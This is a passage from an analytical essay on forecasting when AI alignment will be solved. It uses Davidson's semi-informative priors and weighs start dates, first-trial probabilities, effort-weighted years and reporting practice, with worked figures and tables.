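Whether a first-trial probability of 1/50 belongs with a start date of 1960 or 2000 depends on where it came from. If it reflects how hard the problem looked to someone reading Wiener, it belongs with 1960. If it comes from the history of other technologies, the forecaster should start counting for alignment at the same stage as for those technologies. For example, Davidson's median of 75 years for ambitious technologies suggests a first-trial probability of 1/76. He was timing serious scientific efforts, so the closest match for alignment is probably 2000 or later.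 Counting from 2000 gives 9.0%. Counting from 1960 would give 6.6%, but that would mean comparing the time since alignment was first stated with the time the other technologies took once serious work had begun.

Even 9.0% is probably too high, because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. Davidson tries to correct for this in his conservative estimate of 1/300, which gives 3.0% with a start date of 2000.

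That correction changes the forecast more than any choice of date in the table. With a 2000 start date, going from 1/50 to 1/300 divides the forecast by four, while with 1/50, going from the latest date to the earliest only halves it. Davidson found something similar for AGI when he started from Laplace's rule and varied one input at a time. Start dates between 1800 and 2000 gave forecasts from 7% to 43%, while first-trial probabilities between 1/2 and 1/10,000 gave forecasts from 20% to well under 1%.

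### Giving weight to two dates

A forecaster who can't decide between two start dates can give weight to both. Suppose she initially trusts 1960 and 2014 equally and uses 1/50 with each. If the clock started in 1960, the probability of 66 failures in a row is 49/115, or 43%. If it started in 2014, only the 12 failures since then were in doubt, and their probability is 49/61, or 80%.

To update her weights, she divides each probability by the sum of the two, which gives 35% for 1960 and 65% for 2014. Her ten-year chance is

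0.35 × 8.0% + 0.65 × 14.1% = 12.0%

If she had left the weights at 50% each, she would have got 11.0%. The difference is small here, but leaving the weights alone is a mistake in principle. Davidson explains why with the example of a button that either makes a sound half the time or never makes one. Someone who gives each possibility a 50% chance must think three presses are at least 50% likely to produce no sound. But if they ignore the result of each press, they will give every press a 25% chance of a sound, which makes three silent presses only 42% likely. To avoid this contradiction, they should become more confident after each silent press that the button doesn't work.

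If a forecaster updates her weights on start dates, years of failure shift weight towards later dates. Later dates give higher forecasts, so she becomes more hopeful than she would be with fixed weights. If she is unsure how hard the problem is, failure has the opposite effect, because it shifts weight towards lower first-trial probabilities.

The two effects can partly cancel. Suppose she gives equal weight to four combinations, pairing each of the two dates with first-trial probabilities of 1/50 and 1/300. After the update, she has 59% of her weight on 2014 and 59% on 1/300. Her forecast is 6.6%, slightly lower than the 7.0% she would get from fixed weights. Someone who includes several dates but only one first-trial probability will miss the second effect and be too optimistic.

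The start date also affects how strongly failure suggests that alignment has no solution. A forecaster who initially put the chance of no solution at 10%, and otherwise used 1/50, should now put it at 21% if she counts from 1960 and 12% if she counts from 2014. Her forecast falls to 6.3% with the 1960 start and 12.4% with the 2014 start.

### Why the time-invariant rule gives no weights

The time-invariant rule can't supply these weights, for the same reason it couldn't for carry-over. It gives a probability of zero to both 66 and 12 years of failure, so dividing each probability by their sum means dividing zero by zero.

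A forecaster might try to get round this by returning to Laplace's rule and dividing time into ever shorter trials. With yearly trials, the probability that every trial so far has failed is 1/67 for a 1960 start and 1/13 for a 2014 start. With monthly trials, the probabilities are 1/793 and 1/145. As the trials get shorter, both probabilities shrink towards zero, but their ratio approaches 12 to 66, which would put 15% on 1960 and 85% on 2014 and give a forecast of 40%.

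The ratio settles there only because both histories use trials of the same length. With yearly trials from 1960 and monthly trials from 2014, the probabilities are 1/67 and 1/145, and the record now favours 1960 by about two to one. Trial length doesn't affect Sevilla and Erdil's forecast from a single date, but it does affect a comparison between two dates. A forecaster who uses the same length for both assumes that the fastest plausible rate of success was the same on both views of the problem, which is one of the points in dispute.

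She can still average the two time-invariant forecasts, but she has to use her present weights rather than her initial ones. If her present weights are equal, the average is 29%.

### Counting idle years

We can also handle the uncertainty between 1960 and 2000 without choosing between them, by counting trials instead of calendar years. Davidson defines a trial as a year of sustained research, and notes that a year without research contains no trial. Most years before 2000 had almost no alignment research.

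If each year from 1960 to 2000 counts as a twentieth of a year, those 40 years add up to two. Adding the 26 years since 2000 gives 28 effective years.

| Value of each year from 1960 to 2000 | Effective years | Time-invariant rule | First-trial probability 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 28% | 11.8% |
| A twentieth | 28 | 26% | 11.5% |
| A tenth | 30 | 25% | 11.2% |
| A quarter | 36 | 22% | 10.5% |
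| A half | 46 | 18% | 9.5% |
| A full year | 66 | 13% | 8.0% |

A twentieth is only a guess, although it is higher than the 2–3% that Davidson's weights give an average year before 1956 for AGI. The exact fraction doesn't matter much as long as it is small. Someone who chooses 1960 because Wiener stated the problem then will make almost the same forecast as someone who chooses 2000 because work began then, if they agree that little work was done in between.

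A forecaster who discounts past years because little effort went into them should also weight future years by effort. If an average year since 2000 counts as one full year, and each year of the next decade contains twice as many real attempts, the ten years to the end of 2036 count as 20. With 28 effective years already elapsed and a first-trial probability of 1/50, her forecast is then 20/(50+28+19), or 21%, almost double the 11.5% in the table.

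Doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of attempts, however. Davidson rejected counting each researcher's year as a separate trial because, in a field that kept growing exponentially, the model would give the same probability of success next year after a thousand years of failure as it had before them. He prefers to count each 1% increase in all the research done so far as a trial. Then a field that grows at a steady rate adds the same number of trials every year, however large it becomes.

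If that is the right way to count, a growing field gives no reason to expect more from the next decade than from the last one, unless the growth speeds up. The argument for discounting the years before 2000 would then depend on how slowly the total amount of work grew in those years, not on how small it was. Nobody has good figures for that growth, so the discount remains a rough judgement.

### Choosing the date to suit the forecast

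Under the time-invariant rule, a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing the right start date. To get a ten-year chance p, she needs 10 × (1−p)/p elapsed years, so counting from 1996 gives 25% and counting from 2011 gives 40%. She could easily find an event in either year that looks like the start of the problem.

People also have motives to pick the start date that gives the forecast they want. Somebody trying to reassure investors or regulators would prefer 2023, and somebody trying to slow AI development would prefer 1960. Most forecasters are probably more honest than that, but they may still look harder for objections to a date when its forecast surprises them.

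A low first-trial probability limits how far a late start date can raise the forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, no start date up to the end of 2026 can give a ten-year chance above 17%, and with 1/300 the limit is 3.2%. A forecaster who wanted a higher number would have to raise the first-trial probability as well. Davidson's highest forecasts for AGI came from combining high first-trial probabilities with late start dates. Anyone who chooses both needs a separate argument for each.

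It can be acceptable to look at the forecast before settling on the inputs. Davidson sometimes did this, adjusting inputs and forecasts until they seemed reasonable together. If a start date of 5000 BC makes a modern invention look practically impossible, that is a good reason to doubt the date. This approach is riskier for alignment because the disputed forecasts, 8% and 14%, are both believable, so preferring one is only weak evidence about which date is right.

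A better check is to state the reason for the date first, then apply it to a different problem. Someone who dates the alignment problem from 2016 because researchers could first run experiments then should be willing to date the AGI problem from when machines first became powerful enough for serious attempts, rather than from 1956. If they aren't, they probably have another reason for choosing 2016.

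The list of candidate dates can also bias the result, even if the forecaster gives each date the same weight. Four of the seven dates in the first table fall between 2014 and 2023. If the forecaster starts with equal weights on all seven, uses a first-trial probability of 1/50, and updates on the failures so far, the forecast is 13.3%. Most of the weight is then on the last ten years or so, because that period has more documents that could mark a beginning.

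### What to report

A forecaster should give the start date and the first-trial probability together, because neither means much without the other. She should also say what happened on that date and how she has treated the years before it. For example, "Alignment has been open since 2000" leaves unclear whether each earlier year counts for nothing or for a twentieth of a year, and whether she has already allowed for those years by lowering the first-trial probability.

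It also helps to say which probability a number refers to. Epoch AI's explanatory article gives 4% as Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability of AGI, but his figure is 1/300, and 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. Using 4% as the first-trial probability for alignment, with a start date of 2000, would give a ten-year chance of 17% instead of 3%. That error is much larger than any plausible mistake about the start date would cause.

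She can include other evidence that rules out an early solution. If she is sure that nobody will solve alignment before the end of 2028, for example, she adds two years to the count of failures and subtracts two from the forecast period. The denominator stays the same and the numerator falls from ten to eight, so every figure in the first table falls by a fifth, whatever the start date. When Davidson similarly ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, his central estimate fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

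Finally, a forecaster should round her results. Davidson doesn't think more than one significant figure is meaningful in forecasts like these, and the decimals in the tables are there only to show how the formula behaves. If she counts from the start of sustained work, using a 2000 start date and first-trial probabilities from 1/300 to 1/50, she could report a 3–12% chance that alignment will be solved by the end of 2036. She could add that the upper figure would be 8% with a 1960 start date and 14% with a 2014 one, while the lower figure would stay at about 3%.
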